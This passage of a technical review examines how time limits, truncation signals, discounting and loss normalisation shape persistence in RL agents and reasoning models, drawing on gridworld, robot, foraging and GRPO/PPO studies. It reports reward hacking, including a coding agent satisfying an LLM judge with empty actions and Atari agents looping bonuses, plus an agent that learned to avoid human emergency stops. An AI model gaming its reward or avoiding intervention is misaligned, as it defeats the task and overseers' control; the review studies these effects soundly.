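Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, measured this kind of repetition in coding agents. They rewarded an agent for completing each stage of a plan, with a language model judging some of the stages, and penalised repeated or empty commands. An agent trained without the penalty issued 66.8% more repeated commands than the model it was trained from. It also made 18.7% more tool calls than the agent trained with the penalty, and solved 49.4% of the problems in a standard software benchmark, compared with 56.0%. It had learned to satisfy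 the judge with actions such as printing text and rereading files. Both agents received the stage rewards, so comparing them shows the effect of the penalty, not of rewarding progress.

Their stage rewards are not differences in potential. Returning to a stage counts as a new instance of it, and nothing is deducted at the end, so the formula for the leftover potential does not apply. On impossible tasks, where every attempt fails, steps in a completed stage still score −0.8 and steps in an uncompleted one score −1.2, so training reinforces whatever completes the intermediate stages.

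Other developers have added penalties for repetition. *VAGEN* (2025) reports that agents working from images kept repeating sentences that had earned high rewards, even when the sentences no longer fitted the situation. It deducts 0.1 for responses that are both repetitive and wrong. *HIPIF* (2026), which rewards agents for reaching subgoals in simulated households, found that training was more stable when the penalty began with the second repetition instead of the first. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same problem outside agent tasks. A model rewarded for the content of its critiques began to repeat identical ones. Its responses became excessively long, and its reward for correct final judgements fell.

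Potential-based shaping would remove the extra reward from repetition, and some recent work on language models sets the final potential to zero. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) does so after the last permitted turn, which covers runs that reach the limit. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves that the best policy is unchanged under the same condition, but its experiments set the potential to zero everywhere and so do not test shaping. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes using a learned prediction of response length as the potential, and notes that the usual guarantee no longer applies if this prediction changes during policy training.

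Under group-average training, shaping that is guaranteed not to change the best policy has no effect if each attempt is scored only by its total reward. All attempts at a task start from the same state, so if the final potential is zero, the shaping rewards add up to the same total in every attempt, and subtracting the group average removes them.

Fu and colleagues deliberately keep the final potential of failed runs, which Grześ warned about, and use it as partial credit. They list the intermediate results in a reference solution and reward the model for each one it reaches. Reaching the answer by any route earns full marks. An attempt that reaches nine of ten results and then fails earns 9, while a success earns 10. On synthetic maths problems of medium length, the success rate was 8% with a completion reward, 33% when whole attempts were scored this way, and 42% when each segment was scored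 separately.

They prove that their reward has the same best policies as a completion reward if some policy is certain to reach the answer. This condition fails when the task is impossible, and it can also fail when success is possible but uncertain. Suppose one approach always reaches nine of ten results but never the answer, while another finds the answer 30% of the time and otherwise reaches nothing. The first earns 9 on average and the second earns 3, although only the second can solve the problem.

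Unlike the agent stuck at 90%, a model trained this way keeps its partial credit even if it stops voluntarily. It gains nothing by waiting for a cut-off, but it has a reason to continue while it might still reach another intermediate result. *Fathom-DeepResearch* (2025) gives search agents a similar incentive by crediting failed runs for searches that find new evidence, up to a cap, and reports that lowering the cap shortens the runs.

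Fu and colleagues also trained a small model on very hard maths problems with a limit of either 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. Before training, it solved none of the problems within the shorter limit and 0.4% within the longer one. The model trained with the longer limit learned to guess an answer and stop early. The model trained with the shorter limit did not, and because it never succeeded during training, all its reward came from intermediate results. When both were given 16,000 tokens, the model trained with the shorter limit did better. Fu and colleagues suggest that the chance of finishing within 8,000 tokens encouraged early guessing, but they did not test this explanation separately.

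## Experiments with simulated agents on time limits and discounting

Researchers have tested some of these predictions on simulated agents, including game players, walking robots and foragers. In a simulation, they can change one setting and retrain the agent with everything else fixed, so a consistent difference in behaviour must come from that setting. These agents also start with random networks or empty tables, so they can't have learned persistence from human writing, as a language model might. But their environments are small, and we can't infer from the results how strong the same effects are in a language model.

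Few of these agents had a stop action. The nearest equivalents are standing still when moving carries a penalty, and leaving a source of reward that is running out.

### Three learning targets at a time limit

On an ordinary step, an agent that bootstraps moves its value estimate towards a target: the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next position, r + γV(s′). At a true ending, the target is only r. The designer can handle a time limit in three ways.

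| Treatment of the time limit | Target on an ordinary step | Target on the step that reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|
| True ending, time hidden | r + γV(s′) | r |
| True ending, time shown | r + γV(s′, k − 1) | r |
| Bootstrapping | r + γV(s′) | r + γV(s′) |

In the second row, k is the number of steps left before the move, so the agent keeps a separate estimate for each amount of remaining time.

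Suppose an agent earns 1 on every step, could go on forever, and sees every position as identical. With γ = 0.99, the true value of every position is 100, and an agent that bootstraps at the time limit learns this value. If episodes last 300 steps and the agent can see the time, it learns a value of 95.1 at the start, 63.4 with 100 steps left and 1 on the final step. Those values are correct if the world really ends at step 300.

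An agent that can't see the time gets the target r on one step in 300 and r + γV on all the others. Its single estimate settles where

$$V = 1 + \gamma\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{300}\right)V,$$

which gives 75.2. That is too low at the start of a 300-step task and too high for the last 138 steps. It is also exactly the value for an agent with no time limit and a discount factor of 0.9867, so a hidden ending acts like heavier discounting, just as a constant risk of ending does. Shorter limits do more damage. With 50-step episodes the estimate falls to 34.

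Pardo and colleagues point out that this hidden risk depends on the agent's behaviour. An agent that stays in its starting position for an episode of T steps is cut off there once every T steps, while an agent that always leaves immediately is never cut off there.

### A gridworld with goals out of reach

The gridworld has a goal worth 50 in the top-right corner and a goal worth 20 in the bottom-left. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and staying put carries no penalty. An episode starts in a random cell and ends after three steps, or earlier if the agent reaches a goal. The agents learned with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, using tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate value estimate for every action in every cell.

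The best policy is to walk to the closest goal if it is near enough to reach in time and otherwise to stay put. An agent with a separate table for each time step learned this policy. An agent that wasn't given the time always set off for the closest goal, even from cells where it could not reach it in time. When it starts four moves away, it receives three penalties and no reward in every episode.

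The learning target explains why. A cell next to the larger goal is worth 50 − 1 = 49. From any cell further out, a move may be the first, second or third of the episode. If these are equally likely, one move in three hits the time limit, and the target includes the next cell's value only on the other two:

$$V(s) = -1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\,\gamma \max_{s'} V(s') = -1 + 0.66\,\max_{s'} V(s').$$

Working outwards from the goal gives the following values.

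| Moves to the larger goal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned without seeing the time | 49 | 31.3 | 19.7 | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Correct with three steps left | 49 | 47.5 | 46.0 | 0 | 0 |

The cell four moves away gets a value of 12.0 although no episode that started there ever reached the goal. An agent in that cell can move to the cell three moves away, which has a high estimate because other episodes began there with enough time. High estimates spread from cell to cell in this way, even to cells too far away for the agent to reach the goal in time. By the same calculation, staying put four moves away is estimated at 0.66 × 12.0, or 7.9, which is less than the 12.0 for moving, so the agent moves towards the goal.

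The agent didn't need to know the time remaining to behave well. As Pardo and colleagues note, a rule based on position alone is enough because every episode starts with three steps remaining. The reward favoured staying put in the distant cells, but the agent persisted because of the update. This makes the experiment an unusually clear example of a setting affecting behaviour through the learning rule.

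Methods that learn from complete returns don't have this leak, because walking from four moves away always returns about −3 and staying returns zero. The group-average methods that developers use for language models also score whole episodes, so they should not have this error either.

A third agent bootstrapped at the time limit and learned to head for the goal worth 50 from everywhere, which is the best policy with unlimited time. Even right beside the smaller goal, walking to the larger one is worth more if it is at most 23 moves away. In a real three-step episode, though, an agent beside the smaller goal would give up a certain return of 19 and receive three penalties if the larger goal was too far to reach. Bootstrapping therefore removes one cause of hopeless persistence, but when the deadline is part of the task, it can also teach an agent to pursue goals it can't reach in time.

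### Deadlines that an agent can see

In the Last Moment problem, where an agent should jump only on the final step, a better update can't make up for a missing clock. Take an episode of three steps. Jumping on the first step returns −1, jumping on the second returns 0 and jumping on the third returns 1. An agent that can't tell the steps apart can only choose a probability $p$ of jumping at each one, and its expected return is

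$$-p + p(1-p)^2,$$

which is never above zero. It does best by never jumping. Guessing helps only in a two-step episode, where jumping with probability 1/2 at each step earns 1/4 on average.

In the Queue of Cars problem, a deadline changes how the agent should pursue its goal. The agent drives a car stuck behind slow traffic, nine slots from its exit. Waiting in the queue moves it forward one slot 50% of the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time, but 10% of the time it causes a collision that ends the episode. Only reaching the exit earns a reward.

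With unlimited time and no discounting, the agent should always wait, because it is sure to arrive eventually, while an agent that always overtakes arrives only 35% of the time. If the agent is one slot from the exit with one step left, it should overtake, which gives it an 80% chance of arriving, compared with 50% for waiting. With two steps left, it should wait once and then overtake only if it hasn't moved. This works 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking straight away.

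Pardo and colleagues trained agents on this problem with PPO, a widely used algorithm that trains one network to act and another to estimate values. Agents given the remaining time as an input learned to adjust how much risk they took to the time and distance left. Agents without this input could only learn a fixed mix of safe and dangerous moves for each position, and the mix depended on the random seed.

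The same comparison on 19 standard tasks for simulated robots used the same ten seeds per task for both kinds of agent. Seeing the time made learning better and more stable on several of the tasks. With γ = 0.99, agents that couldn't see the time often did as well at first but then stopped improving. As a walking robot gets better, it falls less and reaches the time limit more often, so the contradictory targets become more frequent. With γ = 1, agents that couldn't see the time often got drastically worse. In the one-position example above, such an agent would settle on a value of 300, although the reward still to come averages only about 150.

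The Hopper, a one-legged robot, earns reward for moving forward and for staying upright. In 300-step episodes, when its input included the time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. Without that input it didn't learn to do this, and with no discounting (γ = 1) it learned to stand in place and collect the reward for staying upright.

### Learning to continue past the cut-off

A robot that dives at step 300 fails if it is meant to keep walking. For tasks that should continue past the time limit, Pardo and colleagues kept the short episodes but bootstrapped from the last state, a method they named partial-episode bootstrapping.

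The Hopper and a two-legged walker trained on 300-step episodes and were tested for up to a million steps. Bootstrapping did significantly better than the standard treatment. A Hopper trained with bootstrapping on episodes of only 200 steps hopped until the test ended at a million steps, which is more than two hours of simulated time and 5,000 times the length of its training episodes.

Hopping is cyclical, so the leg's position at step 200 is much like its position at step 20. If the update never treats step 200 as terminal, the agent has no reason to act differently there. But the Hopper had no option to quit, so the result concerns its ability to keep going rather than a choice between continuing and stopping.

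A task with no natural end gave a similar result. The agent used a ball to push a cube to a target, and then a new target appeared. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually long enough to reach one target. In tests lasting 1,000 steps, the agent that bootstrapped reached far more targets than the standard agent.

Bootstrapping also fixed a problem with experience replay, in which an agent stores old experiences and learns from them repeatedly. Earlier researchers had found that a large store could badly slow learning in a gridworld with a 200-step limit. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this over 30 seeds, but when they bootstrapped at the limit, the size of the store made almost no difference. As an agent improves, it runs out of time in different places, so old records of time-outs are misleading if they are treated as endings, which bootstrapping avoids.

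If the time limit is short and every episode starts in the same place, the agent may never see enough of the environment to learn the accurate value estimates that bootstrapping requires. Varying the starting position helps.

*Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) tested bootstrapping with a different algorithm and physics simulator, training each agent ten times. Bootstrapping again improved learning significantly, especially for the Ant, a four-legged robot, and the HalfCheetah, a running robot. These two reach the 1,000-step limit more readily than the others. The HalfCheetah's episodes end only at the limit, while a Hopper that falls over early ends its episode well before it. The benefit was therefore largest where cut-offs were most common, as the theory predicts.

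Reda and colleagues also varied the bonus that a walking robot receives at every time step for not falling. They trained robots with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, then tested them all without the bonus. A bonus of 1 worked best. Robots trained with no bonus had trouble discovering how to walk, and those trained with a bonus of 5 learned to balance but never took a step forward.

A little algebra shows how a large bonus can have this effect. Suppose standing still earns the bonus $b$ on every step with no risk, while walking earns $b + 1$ but has a chance $h$ of a fall that ends the episode. Walking is better only if

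$$\frac{b+1}{1-\gamma(1-h)} > \frac{b}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad h < \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma b}.$$

At γ = 0.99, the robot should accept about a 1% risk of falling per step when the bonus for staying in the episode is 1, but only a 0.2% risk when the bonus is 5. A robot that is just learning to walk falls much more often than that. A large bonus makes the robot persist at staying in the episode, and it may never walk well enough to learn that walking earns more reward.

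### How software came to separate the two endings

Older versions of Gym did record whether a time limit had caused an ending, but in an extra field that most programmers never read. They relied on the "done" signal and wrote the learning target as

$$y = r + \gamma\,(1 - \text{done})\,V(s'),$$

which turns every cut-off into a true ending. The correction replaces one word:

$$y = r + \gamma\,(1 - \text{terminated})\,V(s').$$

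The Farama Foundation considered alternatives to returning two separate signals, such as returning a discount factor in place of "done", as Google's TensorFlow Agents library did. It rejected that option partly because old programs would have kept running without an error message, so the people who wrote them would not have known that anything was wrong. For tasks with a real deadline, Farama's library also has an add-on that includes the current time step in the agent's observations.

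*Gymnasium* (2024), a paper on the library of the same name, uses a racing car to illustrate the choice between termination and truncation. If the episode ends with a termination signal after a set number of laps, the agent should do as well as possible over exactly those laps. If it ends with a truncation signal, the agent has an incentive to drive as if the race will continue. Choosing the wrong signal could therefore produce a car that ruins its tyres on the last lap of practice or saves them on the last lap of a race.

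Bootstrapping at time limits is now routine. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored experience. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast training code, builds the distinction between reaching a time limit and actually ending an episode into its basic calculations.

Learners that use complete returns can't bootstrap, but they can let episodes run longer. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026) do this in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* when they collect returns to pretrain a value network. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$, the discounted reward lost by stopping after $m$ extra steps is at most $\gamma^m r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so they choose $m$ to make this as small as they like. Keeping the error below 1% of the largest possible value takes 459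 extra steps at γ = 0.99 and about 4,600 at γ = 0.999, so agents that need to look further ahead need many more extra steps.

The same distinction matters when a person interrupts the agent. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could halt a run with an emergency stop. When the training code treated the halt as a true ending, the agent learned to avoid interventions above all else and its success rate collapsed, even though the reward used for fine-tuning was zero everywhere. The researchers switched to treating the halt as a truncation. An ending that the agent can provoke or prevent also changes which actions look worthwhile, as did the contradictory endings caused by time limits in the earlier experiments.

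### Lifting Atari's time limit

Atari video games were for years the standard test for reinforcement learning, and researchers commonly stopped play after five or 30 minutes. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde argued for removing the limit. In easy games such as Atlantis, the agent never dies, so its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed, and a 30-minute score is about six times a five-minute one. Human players had set their world records over several hours.

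They trained two algorithms, Rainbow and an improved version called Rainbow-IQN, with no practical limit on game length, and recorded each agent's score after five minutes, after 30 minutes and at the end of the game. The percentages below show the agents' performance across 58 games on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the human world record.

| Limit on play | Rainbow, median | Rainbow, mean | Rainbow-IQN, median | Rainbow-IQN, mean |
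|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 2.61% | 17.62% |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 2.81% | 20.18% |
| None | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3.13% | 30.89% |

Rainbow-IQN beat the world record in no games with a five-minute limit, in one with a 30-minute limit and in four with no limit. The median score barely changed because in most games the agents died or got stuck long before time ran out. Later agents play much better. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) reports that one of them, Agent57, scored 118% of the world record in Alien.

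These figures come from the same trained agents stopped at different times. They show how a time limit affects the measured score, but not whether training with a limit makes an agent more or less persistent. Testing that would require a second set of agents trained with a limit. Most of the games also had only one training run per algorithm.

Toromanoff and colleagues recommended replacing the cap with a rule that ends a game after five minutes without any reward. Some rule was necessary because a bug could leave games such as BattleZone stuck forever. In one case, more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game. The recommended rule lets an agent play for as long as it keeps scoring.

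A five-minute limit on time without reward doesn't stop an agent that keeps scoring without making progress, because each reward resets the clock. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and the agent learned to collect the same bonus over and over until the game timed out. Similar loops appeared in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. They resemble the behavior of the boat that circled a lagoon in CoastRunners.

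Agents could also learn to do nothing. In Tennis, an untrained player loses many more points than it wins, so the agent learned to avoid losing by never serving. Time limits had been defended partly because they end such games, but Toromanoff and colleagues replied that agents learn to do nothing even with a limit. This makes sense because never serving gives a return of zero however long the episode lasts, so a limit doesn't make it worse than losing.

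### Leaving a fading source of reward

The experiments so far changed how the update treats a cut-off. Changing the discount factor changes the objective itself, and its effect on foraging is easy to predict. An animal eating berries from a bush finds fewer and fewer of them and has to decide when to walk to the next bush. Biologists call such a food source a patch. Leaving a patch means waiting for the next reward, so heavier discounting should make the animal stay longer.

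The marginal value theorem, which the biologist Eric Charnov published in 1976, gives the best time to leave without discounting. Suppose a forager repeatedly spends $n$ steps in a patch, collecting a total of $S(n)$, and then travels for $\tau$ steps to a fresh one. Its average reward per step is

$$A(n) = \frac{S(n)}{n+\tau}.$$

Another step in the patch raises the forager's average reward per step across the whole environment, including travel, only if that step earns more than the average. The forager should therefore leave when the patch's current reward falls to that average. When fresh patches are far apart, the average is lower, so the forager should stay longer.

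Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, simulated patch foraging in a three-dimensional world 32 metres square. It contained two patches, each a half-sphere 4 metres across. Inside a patch, the agent received a reward of 1/30 on the first step and about 1% less on each step after that. Entering one patch restored the other to its full value. The patches changed from white to black as their rewards declined, so the agent could see how much reward was left and didn't have to estimate it from memory.

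The agents took 58 steps on average to travel between patches. With that travel time, the theorem says to leave after 91 steps, when the patch is paying 40% of its starting reward. To include discounting, let $V$ be the value of arriving at a fresh patch. Leaving now is worth $\gamma^\tau V$, and staying for one more step is worth $r(n) + \gamma^{\tau+1} V$, where $r(n)$ is the reward for that step. The forager should stay as long as

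$$r(n) > (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{\tau}\,V.$$

As γ approaches 1, the right side approaches the average reward rate and the rule becomes the marginal value theorem. The rule gives the following stays for this world.

| Discount factor γ | 1 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best number of steps in the patch | 91 | 94 | 104 | 119 | 620 |

At γ = 0.9, the forager should stay until the patch yields just 0.2% of its starting reward. Its objective rewards staying that long, although the behavior would look stubborn to an observer.

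Wispinski and colleagues trained 12 agents, three at each of four discount factors, for 120 million steps each. The distance to the patches varied from 5 to 12 metres across training episodes. They then tested every agent on 50 episodes at each of four distances.

The agents left a patch after 122 steps on average and stayed about 10 steps longer for each extra metre of distance. They stayed 15.8 steps longer than was optimal under the undiscounted theorem. When the researchers included each agent's discount factor in the calculation, the average difference shrank to 0.9 steps, plus or minus about six.

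The undiscounted comparison is fairly lenient. It uses the average reward each agent earned, not what an ideal forager would earn, so an agent that collects less has a later target. The targets averaged about 106 steps, compared with 91 in the worked example.

Errors in opposite directions also cancel out in the small average difference. Even with discounting included, the agents stayed too long when the patches were 6 or 8 metres away and left too early at 12 metres. They stayed longer when the patches were farther away, but not by enough.

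Agents with a higher γ overstayed less, as the theory predicts. (The researchers call this a higher discounting rate, which usually means a lower γ.) Their statistics imply that the four discount factors were close together, about 0.002 apart if evenly spaced. A rise of 0.002 reduced overstaying by between five and six steps, and the rule above gives about six for values near 0.99. The researchers set the discount factor themselves, so the difference is good evidence that a higher γ causes agents to overstay less. The size of the effect is much less certain, because with only 12 agents the data are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from about one step to ten.

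Wispinski and colleagues also examined one trained agent's memory network for signs of how it decided to leave a patch. Some units became more active while the agent was in a patch, and the agent left sooner when their activity rose faster. When the patches were further apart, the activity rose more before the agent left. Neurons in foraging monkeys show a similar build-up. Wispinski and colleagues caution that other strategies could explain the behaviour, so these results don't prove that the agents or the animals decide by accumulating evidence up to a threshold.

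## Experiments with reasoning models on failed and cut-off answers

Few of the simulated agents could choose to stop. A reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers, can stop after any token. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's answer as an episode in which each token is an action. The episode ends when the model writes a special end token, which is the stop action, or when it uses up its token budget, which is truncation.

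At every position the model gives the end token some probability. If this were always 0.1%, answers would average 1,000 tokens, and halving it would double the average. In practice the end token is very unlikely in the middle of an argument and almost certain after a final answer, so persistence depends mostly on how readily the model moves from working to a conclusion. Stopping also means something slightly different here, because a reasoning model that stops has usually submitted an answer, right or wrong, rather than reported that it can't find one.

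### How PPO assigns blame for a wrong answer

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that failure itself makes models write longer answers. Their argument concerns PPO, the algorithm that also trained the agents in the Queue of Cars problem. With no discounting, the surprise at token $t$, compared with what PPO's value function predicted, is

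$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where the reward $r_t$ is zero except at the last token and the value after the end is zero. The advantage of a token adds up its own surprise and all the later ones, scaled down by a factor λ for each token of distance:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

λ looks like a discount factor, but it doesn't change which answers earn the most reward. It only sets how far back credit and blame travel. At λ = 0.95, a common setting, a surprise on the last token counts for 36% of its size 20 tokens earlier and for 0.6% 100 tokens earlier.

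Suppose the value function predicts zero throughout, and the answer turns out to be wrong and scores −0.5. The only surprise is then $R = -0.5$ on the last token. Its weights on that token and the earlier ones add up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so the advantages in the answer sum to about −10 whether it has 1,000 tokens or 10,000. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is proportional to minus the average advantage per token. For an answer of $T$ tokens this gives

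$$L \approx -\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)} = \frac{10}{T}.$$

A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.01, and one of 10,000 tokens has a loss of 0.001. For a right answer with $R = 1$, the loss is −20/T, which is lowest when the answer is short. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours long answers when the model is wrong and short ones when it is right.

The update makes tokens the model wrote less likely if they have negative advantages. It can't adjust the length of an answer directly, so a lower loss does not by itself make a model write more. But the update still leads to a similar prediction. In the example, the end token has the full advantage of −0.5, while a decision to continue made 1,000 tokens earlier has almost none. The update therefore discourages ending at that point and has little effect on the earlier decisions to continue.

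### Training on four problems the model never solved

To test this, Fatemi and colleagues trained a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on four olympiad problems that it had failed to solve in extensive sampling. A correct boxed answer would have scored 1, a wrong boxed answer scored −0.5, and an answer without a box scored −1. Answers were limited to 20,000 tokens. The reward stayed at −0.5 throughout. As the answers grew longer, the loss fell.

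Every answer earned the same reward, so the objective did not favor long answers. Reaching the limit without a boxed answer would have reduced the reward by another 0.5. If training caused the answers to grow longer, it did so through the learning rule.

Fatemi and colleagues overstate their evidence when they call the link between length and loss direct evidence that reducing the loss drives the growth. The loss is 10/T by arithmetic, so it would fall if the answers grew for any other reason. It would also fall if the answers stayed the same length and the value function learned to predict failure. A second run on the same problems, with failure scored as zero, would have been a useful check. An untrained value function already predicts roughly zero, so there would be almost no prediction error and, according to the theory, no growth.

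### When the value function learns to predict failure

The effect depends on the score differing from the value function's prediction. Once the value function predicts −0.5 for these problems, another score of −0.5 produces advantages of zero, and the update pushes the length neither up nor down. That prediction should be easy to learn for four problems that always fail.

The theorem defines $R$ as the reward minus the prediction just before the last token, and it allows the prediction to drift slightly along the way. The bound on this drift does not shrink as the answer gets longer, although the main term does. In a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens, the prediction would have to change by less than 0.00005 per token to guarantee that the main term dominates. Fortunately, most of the drift cancels, because each prediction enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the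 prediction barely changes over the first few dozen tokens, what remains is approximately

$$L \approx -\frac{r - V_0}{T(1-\lambda)},$$

where $r$ is the final reward and $V_0$ is the prediction at the start of the answer. The length effect therefore lasts only as long as the value function, given the problem, predicts a better score than the model goes on to get.

Fatemi and colleagues reply that the value network's prediction will stay too high, because it starts near zero and a penalty for moving away from the network's previous version holds it between zero and the true value. But the previous version also moves. If each update closes 10% of the remaining gap, the prediction reaches −0.497 after 50 updates, and the loss falls from 10/T to about 0.05/T. The penalty therefore slows the learning but doesn't stop it. It would keep the prediction permanently too high only if it tied the network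 to its original version.

This suggests a push towards longer answers that is strong early in training and then fades. It could last longer on a varied set of problems. A value function that can't tell impossible problems from hard ones will predict a reward between the average rewards for the two, so every failure on an impossible problem will still earn less than predicted.

Another of their runs, with λ = 1, raises doubts about the value function, because its learning targets began to grow exponentially at around step 100 although the reward was still −0.5. At λ = 1 all the intermediate predictions cancel, so the target for every token should be exactly −0.5. Something other than the stated reward must have entered the calculation, perhaps a numerical error or an extra penalty.

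The other half of the theory is that success shortens answers. Fatemi and colleagues trained two models with PPO on eight problems and tested them on three sets of maths problems and one of science questions. Average answer length fell by 54% for the smaller model and 40% for the larger one. Average accuracy rose slightly, but only because of a large gain on the science questions. Accuracy fell by one to three percentage points on each set of maths problems.

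The theory predicts shorter answers after success, but there is a simpler explanation. If right answers tend to be shorter than wrong ones to the same problem, any method that reinforces right answers will shorten the average. Before this training, the smaller model's right answers to one set of maths problems averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519, though part of that gap exists because harder problems need more work.

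### Groups in which every answer fails

GRPO, the group-average method, has no value function that could be slow to learn. It also divides each answer's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Fatemi and colleagues work out the resulting advantages when $k$ of $N$ answers are right:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{N-k}}.$$

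| Right answers out of 8 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of a right answer | – | 2.65 | 1 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Advantage of a wrong answer | 0 | −0.38 | −1 | −2.65 | – |

When a model fails every attempt at a problem, PPO can push it towards longer answers until the value function learns to predict the failure. GRPO compares the rewards of the attempts with each other, and because they are all equal, it gives no push, even at the start of training.

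Fatemi and colleagues trained the same small model with GRPO on four olympiad problems it couldn't solve. The reward and the policy loss stayed at zero, but to their surprise the model soon produced outputs of fewer than 80 tokens. They attribute this to the KL penalty, which discourages departures from the original model's behaviour and was the only part of the update still active. They suggest that shorter answers incur less of this penalty. This can't be the full explanation, because the original model incurs no penalty even for long answers. Their graph shows a collapse in the minimum length, so it is not clear how many of the answers were that short.

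Later recipes often omit the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits it and also discards any group of answers that are all right or all wrong. Impossible problems therefore have no influence on training. If a model trained this way persists on them, it must have learned to do so from problems it sometimes solved, or before this training began.

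When a group contains both right and wrong answers, GRPO gives the wrong ones negative advantages. Fatemi and colleagues prove that the loss falls when the end token becomes less likely in a wrong answer or more likely in a right one, but their proof holds every other token fixed. GRPO gives all the tokens in an answer the same advantage, so a wrong answer also makes each earlier decision to continue less likely. If answers of every length are equally likely to be wrong, and the update weights every token equally, these effects cancel on average. Whether failure lengthens answers under GRPO therefore depends on how much weight the update gives to tokens in long and short answers.

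### The dispute over dividing by length

Standard GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers. A token in a 5,000-token answer therefore has a tenth the weight of a token in a 500-token answer. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes right answers shorter and wrong ones longer.

Suppose a model has made a mistake and can either conclude, for a total of 500 tokens, or check its work again, for a total of 5,000. Both answers will be wrong, each with an advantage of −1. Dividing the advantage by the answer's length gives the token that begins the conclusion a push of −1/500 and the token that begins the check a push of −1/5,000. If the model takes each option half the time, the update moves it towards checking again, although checking never helps. Without the division, the two pushes would be equal and the update would favour neither option. If both answers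 were right, the pushes would be positive and the update would favour concluding.

Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer answer has more tokens as well as a larger divisor, so its total contribution need not be smaller. That is true of the total, but the model chooses between concluding and checking at a single token, where only the divisor differs. Their own theorem on right answers makes the same comparison at the first token, where a short answer usually gets a stronger push than a long one because its length is the smaller divisor. Both sides therefore expect standard GRPO to lengthen wrong answers, but they disagree on whether the division is responsible.

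Liu and colleagues tested this with a variant called Dr. GRPO. With it, wrong answers did not keep getting longer during training, and the model reasoned as well as before. This supports their explanation, although Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, so the experiment changed two things at once. Fatemi and colleagues object that removing the length from the divisor makes the loss 1,000 to 30,000 times larger. Dividing every answer's loss by the same constant would restore the scale without favouring any length.

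*RL in Name Only?* (2025) found a similar pattern with a simpler method based on supervised fine-tuning. A model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on right answers. This supports the view that learning from failures lengthens answers, but it doesn't show that the division is the cause. The length bias also doesn't seem to explain differences in accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training only on right answers with training only on wrong answers, and found the same accuracy trends under Dr. GRPO as under the standard method.

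Liu and colleagues looked at several popular open-source versions of PPO for language models and found that all of them, like GRPO, divide the loss by the length of the answer, although PPO's objective, as they write it, doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every block of text has the same length and the division only changes the scale. The 10/T in the PPO result comes from this division. If the code summed the loss instead of averaging it, a wrong answer would have a loss of 10 at any length. The extra blame on the end token would remain, since it comes from λ.

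Some of R1-Zero's readiness to try again must have come from text it had learned from before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from an existing model by reinforcement learning alone. Its answers grew steadily longer during this training, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect on its work. When Liu and colleagues gave 500 maths questions to the existing model, it already wrote things like "Aha" and "wait", and went back to check its steps. R1-Zero did this more often, but answers in which it did so were not necessarily more accurate.

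Answers can get longer as a model improves. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that one model's answers grew from about 300 tokens to over 1,200 in 80 rounds of training, while its accuracy more than tripled. But in some unstable runs, models repeated the same content until they hit the length limit. Judged by token count, this would look like extreme persistence, although the models had stopped working on the problem.

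### Leaving cut-off answers out of the update

By default, *DAPO* gave answers that were cut off at the length limit a negative reward, like wrong answers. To avoid penalising sound reasoning, it tried truncation masking instead, and the score on a set of problems from the AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 30% to 36%. *DAPO* added its other changes on top of this one, so the size of the gain may depend on the order.

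Masking also creates an incentive. For example, a group of eight answers might contain two right answers scored 1, four wrong answers scored −1, and two cut-off answers.

| Treatment of cut-off answers | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Advantage if cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as wrong | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Left out of the group and the update | 1.41 | −0.71 | 0 |

With masking, the update discourages a wrong answer that ends but not one that hits the limit, so a model heading for a wrong answer would do better never to finish. Zhou and colleagues derived the same bias from the chance of finishing. The update never reinforces cut-off answers directly. It makes finished wrong answers less likely, and the probability they lose goes partly to right answers and partly to unfinished ones.

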